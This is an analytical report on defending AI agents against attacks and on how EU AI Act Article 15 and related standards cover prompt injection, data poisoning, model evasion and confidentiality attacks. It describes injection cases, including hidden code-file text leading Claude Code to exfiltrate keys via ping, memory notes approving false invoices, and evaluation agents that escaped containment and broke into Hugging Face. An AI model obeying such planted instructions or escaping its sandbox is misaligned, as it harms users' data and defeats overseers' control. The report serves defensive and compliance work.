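Least privilege is easier to add to an existing agent than a new architecture is. Progent, for example, checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small model, where it reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one such attack. The rules are also hard to choose. On Li and colleagues' open-ended tasks, which involve more tools, Progent gradually blocked most of the tools the agent needed.

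Systems can also ask a person to approve sensitive actions, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones. Approval can also fail if it is too broad. In Dongol's example, a user approves a reply, which the system records as permission to send one message. An injection can use that permission to send private data, and the system then blocks the real reply. If the approval covers the exact text and recipient, an injected message can get through only if it is identical. But exact approval requires more reading, which makes fatigue worse. A system can reduce this burden by asking only when untrusted data would affect a consequential action.

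Some commercial products combine several of these measures. As of October 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used a model to assess planned actions, alongside fixed permission rules and an optional sandbox (a restricted environment enforced by the operating system). An earlier flaw showed that one gap can defeat permission rules. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. A hidden instruction in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them to an attacker in the web address that "ping" looked up.

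*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a more serious failure that involved no outsider. During OpenAI's internal evaluations in 2026, agents that were supposed to have no direct internet access got out through a shared service for downloading software packages and broke into Hugging Face. The position paper argues that this was a failure to check every route, and doesn't show that containment is hopeless. That is fair, but it also means that a guarantee about permitted actions is only as reliable as the software that enforces it.

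### Guarantees and their cost

Li and colleagues tested both approaches on the same open-ended tasks. These are the results with GPT-4o, an older model:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 63% | 31% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10% | 1.7% |
| Progent (permission rules) | 7% | 1.7% |
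| DRIFT (initial plan, with checks on later changes) | 30% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL (fixed plan) | 0% | 0% |

Every defence that kept the attack success rate below 2% also made the agent fail at least two fifths of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The attacks all followed one fixed, well-known template, so an attacker who adapted would probably succeed more often, especially against the filters.

Training a model to resist prompt injection or adding a filter can't guarantee that attacks will fail. The provider can report how often the tested attacks succeed, but has to measure this again when attacks improve or the product changes. These defenses do let the agent take on open-ended work, unless they make it too cautious.

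Designs such as CaMeL can guarantee that hidden text will not trigger an action outside the plan or send data where the rules forbid it. This holds even if the model is completely fooled, provided that the rules are right and nothing bypasses them. However, these designs need extra computation, someone has to write the rules, and they can't handle tasks that nobody can plan in advance.

Neither approach guarantees a correct summary or score, but the system can limit the damage by giving each document to a separate model that returns only a number or a yes or no. A malicious document can then distort its own result but not those of the other documents.

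## What Article 15 of the AI Act requires, and which attacks it covers

The AI Act's cybersecurity rule for high-risk systems, Article 15(5), is three sentences long and names neither model inversion nor prompt injection. Whether it covers them, and how well a provider has to defend against them, depends on a few general phrases. Courts have not had to interpret these phrases because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. There was also no guidance on them in May 2026, when the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covered only which systems are high-risk and left the requirements to later guidelines.

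The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, contains a general duty, a rule on proportion and a list of attacks:

- High-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses in the system.
- The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".
- Against weaknesses specific to AI, the solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

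### Accidents and attacks

Article 15 also requires robustness, which the Act does not define. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, distinguish robustness, the subject of Article 15(4), which is protection against unintentional errors and faults, from cybersecurity, which is protection against deliberate attacks. For example, a model that misreads scans from a hospital's new X-ray machine because the images look slightly different has a robustness problem, but if someone alters an image so that the model misses a tumour, that is a cybersecurity problem.

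In machine learning, "adversarial robustness" means resistance to deliberately altered inputs, which Article 15 treats as cybersecurity rather than robustness. The Act is not quite consistent, since Recital 27 puts resistance to attacks under "technical robustness". Nolte and colleagues think this is a remnant of the 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds. A provider that pays for a "robustness test" should therefore check whether the test includes attacks.

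Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after they go on the market to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. For example, a bank's credit model might keep learning from the loans it approves. If it wrongly rejects people from one district, it gets no data on whether they would have repaid, so nothing corrects the error. Nolte and colleagues point out that feedback can also affect a model that no longer learns, because its decisions may change the population it later assesses. Article 15(4)'s rule on feedback loops doesn't cover that model, but the provider may still have to act because Article 15(1) requires consistent accuracy. Attackers can also exploit a loop, for instance by sending false feedback for the system to learn from, which is data poisoning and falls under Article 15(5).

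Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for cybersecurity is slightly lower, since providers have more control over their own errors than over attackers. The inference is reasonable but may make little practical difference, because Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to reduce the risks they identify as far as technically feasible. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page makes no exception for risks from attackers.

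Article 15(4) requires "technical and organisational measures", while Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. Vetting the people who label training data is an organisational measure, and it may do more against a dishonest labeller than any filter. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether Article 15(5) implies such measures. Recital 76 calls for "suitable measures, such as security controls", a phrase that is not limited to technology. Providers would be unwise to skip organisational measures because Article 15(5) doesn't mention them, especially as Article 10 already requires providers to manage their training data.

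### How much protection, and of what kind

The "relevant circumstances" are probably all known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect a system's security. Nolte and colleagues derive this from Article 13, which requires providers to describe such circumstances in the instructions for use. They take "the risks" to mean risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, the three interests the Act protects. On this reading, if a competitor copies a provider's model, the provider's loss matters little under Article 15 unless the copy also helps attackers recover personal data or prepare other attacks.

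The same weakness can therefore require different measures in different products. A language model that drafts letters for a clerk to check needs less protection than the same model in a system that decides on asylum applications.

"Where appropriate" lets providers leave out measures that are irrelevant to their system. For example, a model that takes only numbers as input needs no defence against prompt injection. It is less clear whether providers may also omit a useful measure because it is expensive. The wording could support that argument, but the proportionality rule refers to circumstances and risks and does not mention cost. A provider that omits an expensive measure would at least have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

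The five verbs require more than keeping attackers out. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, explains the odd phrase "control for" as limiting or containing the consequences of an attack. The Act gives no examples, but the measures might include these:

| Verb | Data poisoning | Model inversion | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Check who supplied the data | Train with differential privacy | Keep untrusted text away from models with tools |
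| Detect | Search the data for outliers | Look for long series of similar queries | Look for failed tool calls |
| Respond to | Withdraw the affected model | Suspend the account | Stop the agent and block its access |
| Resolve | Remove the poison and retrain | Retrain the model or restrict access to it | Delete the planted text and close the route it took |
| Control for | Have a person review important outputs | Reveal less in each answer | Limit what the agent may do |

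Some of these combinations have limits that no provider can overcome. A provider may be able to delete a planted document in minutes, but nobody can take back personal data that an attacker has already reconstructed. Resolving a confidentiality attack therefore mainly protects people whose data has not yet leaked.

Article 15 applies to whole systems, whereas most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results, though they acknowledge that defences can affect one another. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, for example, a filter against hacking weakened the protection against prompt injection. Providers therefore also have to test the finished product.

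A system must also perform "consistently" throughout its life cycle, a term the Act also does not define. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in performance over time could indicate consistency. An average can hide a dangerous period. If attacks succeed 1% of the time for eleven months and 49% of the time in the month after a faulty update, the yearly average is only 5%, but attackers who notice the update can concentrate their attempts in that month.

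### Model evasion

In model evasion, the attacker changes only the input. For an image x with the right answer y, the attacker's problem is to

choose c to maximise loss(f_θ(x + c), y), with no pixel changed by more than m

where c is the change to the image, m is the largest change allowed per pixel, and f_θ is again the model with weights θ. Like model inversion, evasion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image, but it does so to raise the loss.

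Changes too small for a person to notice can be enough because their effects add up. Take a simple model that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02 and reports a tumour if the total is above zero. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2

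Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the total by only about

√10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02

Random noise will almost never hide the tumour in a scan with a total of 1, but the attack, which is equally faint, will. A system can therefore pass every test for accidental noise under Article 15(4) and still fail under Article 15(5).

An evasive input does not have to be a slightly altered version of a normal one. The law firm Lewis Silkin gives the example of spammers who put their message in a picture, where a text-only filter will miss it.

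The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs. Instead of the average loss on ordinary examples, the training program minimises

(1/n) · Σ max over c of loss(f_θ(xᵢ + c), yᵢ)

Adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each example before adjusting the weights, which requires much more computation than ordinary training. It protects mainly against the kind of change the developer searched for. Nolte and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether resistance to these changes must reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The Act requires an appropriate level of both, and providers must record any trade-off they make in the technical documentation.

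Testers usually measure resistance to evasion by how much a model's accuracy falls under attack, so the result depends on which accuracy metric they use. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 scans correctly, 50 of which show a tumour. After an attack, it misses 40 of the tumours and gets everything else right. The share of correct answers falls from 100% to 96%, but the share of tumours found falls from 100% to 20%. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use but lets them choose which to use. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some metrics than others.

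Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not name cybersecurity, so providers cannot count on an official test of how well a system resists attacks.

### Where model inversion and prompt injection fit

Model inversion is a confidentiality attack. Nolte and colleagues define confidentiality attacks as attempts to extract information about the training data or the model. Recital 76 mentions membership inference, a closely related attack, and the draft standard lists model inversion by name.

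The general duty fits model inversion less well. It concerns attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and someone who reconstructs a face from a model's normal answers alters none of these. Recital 76 also includes attempts to compromise AI systems' "security properties", but recitals are not binding. A provider's duty to defend against inversion therefore comes mainly from the list of attacks in Article 15.

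It is less clear whether Article 15 covers prompt injection. The closest entry in its list is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A hidden sentence that raises a job applicant's score fits this wording well, because the applicant designed the input and the score is wrong. However, the article adds "adversarial examples or model evasion" in brackets, which are established terms in machine learning. In evasion, each input has a right answer and the model gives a wrong one. An agent that forwards a file because of a hidden instruction has interpreted that instruction correctly, so on a narrow reading it has made no mistake.

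The broader reading is more convincing. Nothing in the article limits mistakes to wrong classifications. An employee who follows a forged order from the boss has made a mistake, even if they understood every word of it. The agent made a similar mistake when it treated a stranger's text as an order from someone entitled to give one.

The other term that could cover prompt injection is "model flaws", which Nolte and colleagues note has no established meaning in machine learning. It could refer only to programming errors, which would exclude prompt injection, because a language model that follows instructions in its input is working as its developers built it. They prefer to include any flaw that lets attackers exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, and a model's inability to separate instructions from data would then qualify. Every language model would be flawed in this sense, but a weakness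 is still a weakness when all competing products share it. The draft standard's interpretation is also broad and includes "insufficient constraints on model behaviour".

Even a provider that denied that prompt injection fits either category would have to defend against it, because someone who makes an agent forward a file has altered the agent's use and outputs within the meaning of the general duty. The provider could argue only that it need not take all five kinds of measure, and that argument would probably fail. Nolte and colleagues regard the list as non-exhaustive, so it can cover attacks it does not name.

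They also propose classifying a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when the provider replaced the AI model with rules written by people. Prompt injection is specific to AI under this test, because a program that only counts the years of experience in a CV would not follow an instruction hidden in the text. The "123456" password at McHire would be just as weak whatever program it protected, so it is not an AI-specific vulnerability.

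The test is less useful for mixed flaws. Langroid, the toolkit that evaluated expressions written by a language model, had a flaw that counts as AI-specific because fixed rules would never have produced a malicious expression. The repair is still ordinary programming, so classifying a flaw as AI-specific does not mean that the provider needs an AI-specific defence.

### Who counts as an unauthorised third party

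A customer logs in to an insurer's chatbot and types instructions that make it reveal its confidential rules for assessing claims. The customer is authorised to use the chatbot and has a contract with the insurer. Read literally, "unauthorised third parties" might therefore include only outsiders, such as hackers with stolen passwords. On the other reading, the customer has permission to ask questions but not to override the system's instructions, and becomes unauthorised by overriding them.

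The structure of the article supports the second reading. Attackers can carry out model inversion and membership inference through ordinary accounts, so excluding account holders would remove many of the confidentiality attacks that the article expressly lists. Recital 76 is weaker evidence. It uses "malicious" instead of "unauthorised", which suggests that what a person does matters more than whether they have a login, but the text on the European Commission's *Recital 77* page uses "unauthorised" again.

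Article 15 may not cover a deployer that attacks its own system, such as an insurer that deliberately overrides the provider's safeguards. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, so it is hard to call it a third party. The provider would still have to consider such attacks under Article 9, which covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

An insider is harder to fit into the wording. Suppose one of the provider's own employees, who has permission to label scans, deliberately mislabels 40 of them. The employee has authorised access and is not a third party in the usual sense. If the same person worked for an outside contractor, "third party" would fit. A literal reading would therefore make the duty depend on who employed the labeller, even though the false labels and the damage would be the same.

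The duty to take measures against data poisoning should cover the employee, even if the general duty does not. The list of attacks refers to attempts to manipulate the training data without specifying who makes them. Excluding insiders would also leave a gap between the two paragraphs, because Article 15(4) deals with accidents and the mislabelling was deliberate. In practice, a provider can hardly limit its checks to outsiders, since it has to find false labels before it can find out who added them.

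### Attacks that fit more than one category

If someone publishes false medical advice online to manipulate the training data a developer's crawler collects, this is better read as an attack under Article 15(5). A provider could argue that nobody did anything unauthorised, because the publisher broke into nothing and may publish almost anything. But the publisher had no permission to manipulate the developer's training data, which is the conduct Article 15(5) lists. The provider's argument would also exclude most known ways of poisoning web data, including buying expired domains. If the publisher sincerely believed the advice, there was no attack, and the provider's duties come from Article 15(4) and Article 10. Providers can rarely tell the two cases apart, so they need checks that work for both.

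The same page can also be used for prompt injection if it contains hidden instructions. The attack is data poisoning if the system trains on the page, and indirect prompt injection if an agent opens it during a task.

If the page poisoned a general-purpose model that another company builds into its product unchanged, that company has no training data of its own to protect. The article describes model poisoning as an attack on pre-trained components "used in training", and a company that only adds a system prompt does no training. The list therefore misses this very common case if it is read literally. The general duty still applies, because a backdoor lets an outsider alter the product's outputs.

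A document planted in a retrieval index could count as data poisoning or prompt injection. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so under the Act's definitions the document is an input, not training data. If it contains instructions, the attack is prompt injection. The draft standard, however, extends data poisoning to data used in retrieval. That definition fits a document with no instructions, such as a false dosage table in a hospital's index. A model that repeats the table is following its source correctly, and a filter that looks for instructions won't detect the attack. The hospital's system needs controls on who may add documents, however the attack is classified.

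Instructions saved in an agent's memory are similar but take effect later. Suppose a web page tells an agent to save a note that a certain supplier's invoices need no approval. A week later, the agent loads the note and pays a false invoice. This is better described as delayed prompt injection than as data poisoning, because although the attacker changed stored data that shapes future behaviour, saving a note doesn't change the model's weights. If the provider later trains a model on the agent's saved notes, the attack becomes data poisoning as well. The agent's output has also become its later input, as in a feedback loop, but the feedback rule in Article 15(4) is about biased outputs in systems that continue to learn. By the time of the payment, the web page is no longer in the agent's input, so to detect the attack, the provider has to check what the agent writes to its memory.

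An attacker might also poison training data so that the model reveals other people's records when its input contains a trigger. This attack uses data poisoning to breach confidentiality, and Article 15 does not confine an attack to one category. A provider that treated it only as poisoning might test for wrong answers and find none. Limiting the number of queries, as a provider might do against a confidentiality attack, may not prevent it either, because a single query with the trigger could be enough.

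### Complying without a complete defence

In 2024, Lewis Silkin compared Article 15 with a US government report and quoted the report's warning that developers have "no foolproof defence" against attacks on AI. There is still no such defence against prompt injection in agents that do open-ended work. If Article 15 required immunity to attack, nobody could lawfully sell such an agent for a high-risk use.

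The Act does not require AI systems to be immune to attack. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" and provides for "risks that cannot be eliminated". Nolte and colleagues conclude that the law cannot require complex models to resist every attack, because nobody can foresee all attacks and attackers adapt to defences. A successful attack therefore does not by itself prove that the provider broke the law.

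But a provider that has reduced a risk as far as feasible may still fail to comply, because the remaining risk must also be acceptable. Suppose an agent faces 10,000 injection attempts a year and ten succeed. The risk may be acceptable if each success puts a wrong sentence into a draft that a clerk will check, but probably not if each one releases a patient's medical record, even if no competitor does better. In the second case, the provider would have to restrict the agent's access, add human approval or give up that use.

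How much usefulness a provider must give up for security is also debatable. CaMeL, the design that fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, can guarantee that hidden instructions won't add actions to the plan. On a strict reading of Article 9, such protection is technically feasible and therefore compulsory. But CaMeL fails at open-ended tasks, and a system that cannot do its job can hardly meet Article 15's accuracy requirement. Article 9(4) allows for this conflict by calling for an "appropriate balance" between the requirements.

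The strict reading is more persuasive for tasks that an agent can plan in advance, because CaMeL completed almost as many of these as an undefended system did. A provider whose agent only processes invoices would need a good reason to leave out this kind of protection. For open-ended tasks, a provider may use weaker defences, but it has to show that the larger remaining risk is acceptable.

Article 9(8) requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so they must decide before testing what attack success rate they will tolerate. A meaningful threshold also has to specify the attacker's skill, knowledge and number of attempts. In Anthropic's coding tests, for example, Fable 5.1 would have met a 10% threshold against one automated attacker but missed it against a stronger one.

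What counts as appropriate will change over time, because Article 8 ties the requirements to the generally acknowledged state of the art. A filter among the best available in 2027 may be inadequate by 2029, even if the product has not changed.

EU legislators took a similar approach in 2026 when they banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images. Under a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. The ban is a separate rule with its own wording, so it only weakly supports reading Article 15 the same way.

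Lewis Silkin advises providers to test regularly, examine their suppliers and document their decisions, so that they can show their measures were appropriate. These records will help a provider explain why a new and sophisticated attack succeeded. They will help much less if the attack was well known and an affordable defence would have stopped it, because Article 15 requires the system itself to be resilient.

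## Standards and other ways of showing compliance

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to show that the system meets Article 15, which contains no test methods or target figures. EU law provides three optional shortcuts: following a harmonised standard, issuing a declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act (the EU's law on the security of digital products), or obtaining a cybersecurity certificate. A provider that uses none of them has to argue from the wording of the article itself that its system complies.

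### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard starts when the European Commission asks one or more of the three official standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write it. After they publish it, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The presumption of conformity begins only with that citation, so a published standard can go months without this legal effect.

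From then on, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to explain why the provider's defences are not appropriate, whereas without this presumption the provider would have to explain why they are. The European Commission's request for the AI standards limits the presumption to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A provider that fully followed a cybersecurity standard could therefore still break Article 15 by selling an inaccurate model.

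The first standard to complete this process for the AI Act was EN 18286, which covers quality management, a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and maintaining its systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It mainly concerns Article 17 and gives no presumption of conformity for resistance to attacks, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything".

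### What the draft cybersecurity standard covers

The standard meant for Article 15(5), prEN 18282, is still a draft. A joint working group of CEN and CENELEC wrote it, and the two bodies issued it for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Its contents list, introduction, scope and many of its definitions are free to read. The full German edition costs at least €149.80, according to the German standards body's catalogue (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

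The clauses follow a chain of reasoning from the system's circumstances to its defences. A hospital assistant that answers dosage questions from a collection of documents could go through it like this (the example is invented):

1. Circumstances: 40 employees can add documents to the collection.
2. Vulnerabilities: the model repeats what the documents contain, whether or not it is true.
3. Threats: someone plants a false dosage table.
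4. Risks: a patient receives an overdose. The provider estimates how likely and how serious this is.
5. Measures: a pharmacist approves every new document.

Further clauses cover testing and documentation. The order suits Article 15, which requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A provider that started with a list of defences might buy a prompt injection filter without checking who can edit the documents its AI system reads.

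The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk could mislead providers at the fourth step. It comes from the Cyber Resilience Act and refers to "loss or disruption", and a note adds that threats may "cause harm to an organization". The AI Act is concerned with harm to people. If an attacker uses membership inference to learn that a patient has HIV, the hospital's system keeps running and the hospital may lose nothing. The draft's introduction mentions health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider should count the harm to the patient even though the definition doesn't mention it.

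The clause on measures has 25 sub-clauses, one for each combination of the five kinds of attack in Article 15 and the five actions it lists: prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for. This helps providers, who tend to think first of prevention, to consider the other four actions too.

Generative AI, including language models, has its own sub-clause, which is not divided according to the five verbs. The sub-clause is at most about a page long, because it starts on page 35 after three other sub-clauses and the testing clause begins on page 36. Data poisoning gets about two pages. Prompt injection is the attack with the least reliable defences, so a single page on all threats to generative models seems too little, unless other clauses also cover prompt injection.

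The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, which the Act never names, and its definitions of other attacks may well cover them too. Its definition of an adversarial example requires a "small perturbation" of a normal input, which hardly describes a hidden paragraph of instructions. But it defines model evasion much more broadly, as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, and this would include prompt injection. Its definition of a confidentiality attack includes extracting system prompts, so a customer who talks a chatbot into printing its confidential instructions would be carrying out both a direct injection and a confidentiality attack.

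The testing clause has headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. It also covers which events in a system's life trigger new tests. One heading sensibly covers assumptions about what the attacker knows, since a test result means little without those assumptions, as Anthropic's coding tests showed.

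The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, but the general duty in Article 15(5) covers weaknesses of any kind, so a provider would need other evidence that its conventional security complies. For example, a recruitment platform with an easily guessed administrator password could satisfy every clause on AI-specific attacks, and its provider would still have broken the general duty. Recommendations on organisational controls, such as a management system for AI, are in an "informative" annex, which is not binding.

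### Objective criteria and alternative measures

According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. But its introduction allows alternative measures where specific techniques "are not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. This exception could undermine that commitment, depending on what the criteria measure.

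Suppose a clinic's supplier wants to stop outsiders from learning whose records trained a model. Differential privacy would reduce the model's accuracy too much, so the supplier limits access and queries instead. A criterion based on results could apply to both solutions, for example by requiring that the strongest known attack identify fewer than 1% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging no more than 0.1% of everyone else as being in it. The supplier could choose its technique freely, and an assessor could still check whether it worked. But if the criterion were "use differential privacy", the exception would remove it and leave no criterion for judging the alternative.

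The draft's layout suggests that it contains few general thresholds. The sub-clause on acceptance criteria takes up only part of page 39, where three other sub-clauses also begin. That is enough space for rules on how a provider should set its limits, but hardly enough for figures covering every kind of attack and system. The clauses on individual measures might contain figures.

There is a good case for leaving numerical limits on attack success out of the standards. A maximum success rate for prompt injection would be obsolete as soon as someone developed a better attack, and standards take years to revise. The standards could instead have assessors check whether the provider described the attacker, set a threshold in advance, ran the test and recorded the result. These criteria would be objective, since two assessors could agree on whether they were met. A provider could still choose a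 lenient threshold, and the main safeguard against that would be Article 9's requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable.

Whether "reasonably attainable" includes cost also matters, because Article 15's proportionality rule does not mention cost. If the standard let a provider skip an effective defence because it was expensive, the standard might require less than the Act. The Commission's review is supposed to catch such differences before the standard creates a presumption of conformity. After that, an authority would probably have to challenge the provider's justification for using the exception, because a provider that used it properly would still be following the standard.

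### When the draft could take effect

According to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026*, a 12-week ballot on the draft began on 7 May 2026. It should therefore have ended on 30 July, but the result does not appear to be public. In mid-November, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in an EU-funded standards database, still listed the document as a draft. The working group normally revises a draft in response to comments before a formal vote, so the published standard may differ from the May text.

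In June, the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft gave 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. If the Commission took as long as it did with EN 18286, about three months, the presumption of conformity would begin in mid-April 2027. Providers of Annex III systems would have seven and a half months to use the standard before their duties start on 2 December 2027.

The draft standard was due to go out for comment in August 2025 but went out more than eight months late. Another delay of the same length would move the presumption of conformity to late December 2027, after the duties had started, because the duties apply from a fixed date whether or not the standard is ready.

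The cybersecurity draft also depends on prEN 18228, which CEN and CENELEC are writing for the provider's general risk management process. It contains no risk management system of its own and feeds its findings into that process. German experts could comment on prEN 18228 until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), about four months after the German deadline for the cybersecurity draft. A provider may therefore have a finished method for identifying attacks before it has an agreed method for deciding which risks are acceptable.

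On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters for security because most of the practical detail will be in documents that committees write and standards bodies sell.

### ETSI's published standard

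ETSI adopted its own AI security standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. It has 13 principles in five phases:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | Raise awareness of threats; design for security as well as performance; evaluate threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | Identify and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test and evaluate |
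| Secure deployment | Communicate with users and affected people |
| Secure maintenance | Provide updates and patches; monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | Dispose of data and models properly |

The standard applies to AI systems in general, except those that academics build only for research and will never deploy. For each principle, it indicates who in the supply chain is mainly responsible. It also covers ordinary infrastructure, which the CEN-CENELEC draft excludes, and the disposal of data and models. The CEN-CENELEC draft follows Article 15 more closely because it has separate measures for each attack the article lists.

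Following ETSI's standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The standard lists the Act only as background reading, and the certification company AI CERTs reports that the Official Journal does not cite the standard. AI CERTs is not an authority on EU law, but CEN-CENELEC's description of EN 18286 supports its report. CEN-CENELEC calls EN 18286 the first standard published in support of the Act, seven months after ETSI adopted its own.

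ETSI's standard is still useful to providers because a published European standard is good evidence of the state of the art, which the Act ties its requirements to. For example, a provider that kept none of the data records the standard requires would have trouble explaining why. ETSI has also published a specification for assessing conformity and a guide with examples. A company can use these to demonstrate its security to customers, but an authority need not accept the result as proof that the company complies with Article 15.

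### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", such as routers, browsers and connected door locks. These products also include some high-risk AI systems, for example exam software that students install on their laptops and that flags suspected cheating, a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act.

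Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets such a product count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 12 CRA*. It sets three conditions:

- The product meets the essential requirements for its security properties.
- The manufacturer's procedures meet the requirements for handling vulnerabilities.
- The declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates "the level of cybersecurity protection required under Article 15".

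Under the condition about the declaration, a manufacturer of exam software has to show more than encrypted connections and secure updates. It also has to show that the software reaches the level of protection in Article 15, which includes protection against data poisoning and evasion. The main benefit is less paperwork, since one declaration can serve both laws. Accuracy and robustness remain separate requirements under the AI Act.

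The July 2026 amendment repeated this rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act. According to its recitals, this was meant to make the rule more visible, and the relationship between the two laws "should not be affected". The amendment therefore created no new exemption, and a provider that meets only the general product requirements does not benefit from Article 42(3).

Not every high-risk system can use the Cyber Resilience Act to show compliance. That Act covers remote data processing that supports a product, such as the cloud service behind a smart lock, but a tool that customers use only through a website may not count as a product with digital elements. Its provider would then have to show compliance in another way.

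### Whether product security covers poisoning and injection

It is less clear whether the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements cover attacks on AI. They apply to everything from microprocessors to password managers. According to the Act's recitals, a manufacturer uses a risk assessment of its product to decide which of the required security properties are relevant. A manufacturer that overlooked data poisoning in that assessment could overlook it throughout the process.

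Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, the risk assessment for high-risk AI should consider "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks" and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Prompt injection isn't listed, but the words "such as" mean the recital could cover it. The recital is not binding, but it is consistent with the binding condition about the declaration, so a manufacturer that ignored these attacks would have a weak case for compliance.

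The requirements are hard to apply to prompt injection. Manufacturers are meant to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" that might affect the products' security, but every language model that reads text from strangers has such a vulnerability, and nobody can remove it completely. If a requirement does not suit the nature of a product, the recitals let the manufacturer justify omitting it and deal with the risk by other means, such as limiting the product to trusted environments. For example, an agent might open only documents that the company's own staff wrote. Manufacturers may also warn users about the risk, but a warning alone would hardly satisfy Article 15.

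The requirements on handling vulnerabilities may add more protection. They apply throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years, and include free security updates. Manufacturers should provide these updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. This often won't be feasible with AI, because retraining a model to resist an attack can change how it behaves elsewhere. For example, after a school installs a security update to its exam software, the software may flag different students.

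Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also at an early stage. The first came out on 18 November 2026 and sets out general principles for many types of product, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. More than 30 others are in preparation. None of the Commission's example products is an AI system, so manufacturers will probably have to combine these standards with prEN 18282.

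### Nine days in December 2027

The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, but Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies only from 11 December 2027. Article 42(3) of the AI Act is already in force, so a provider might try to rely on it during the nine days in between. This would probably fail, because Article 42(3) depends on the conditions in Article 12, including a declaration issued under the Cyber Resilience Act. A manufacturer probably cannot issue a valid declaration under rules that do not yet apply.

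The gap will affect few companies because it applies only to Annex III systems that are also products with digital elements and that go on sale for the first time, or after a significant design change, between 2 and 10 December. Providers of these systems can show compliance with Article 15 directly. Most of the work is the same, since the later declaration must demonstrate the Article 15 level of protection anyway. Annex I systems have no gap because their duties start in August 2028.

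### Cybersecurity certificates

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system is presumed to meet the requirements of Article 15 if it is certified under a European scheme based on the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 and the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. As with a standard, the presumption extends only as far as the certificate covers those requirements.

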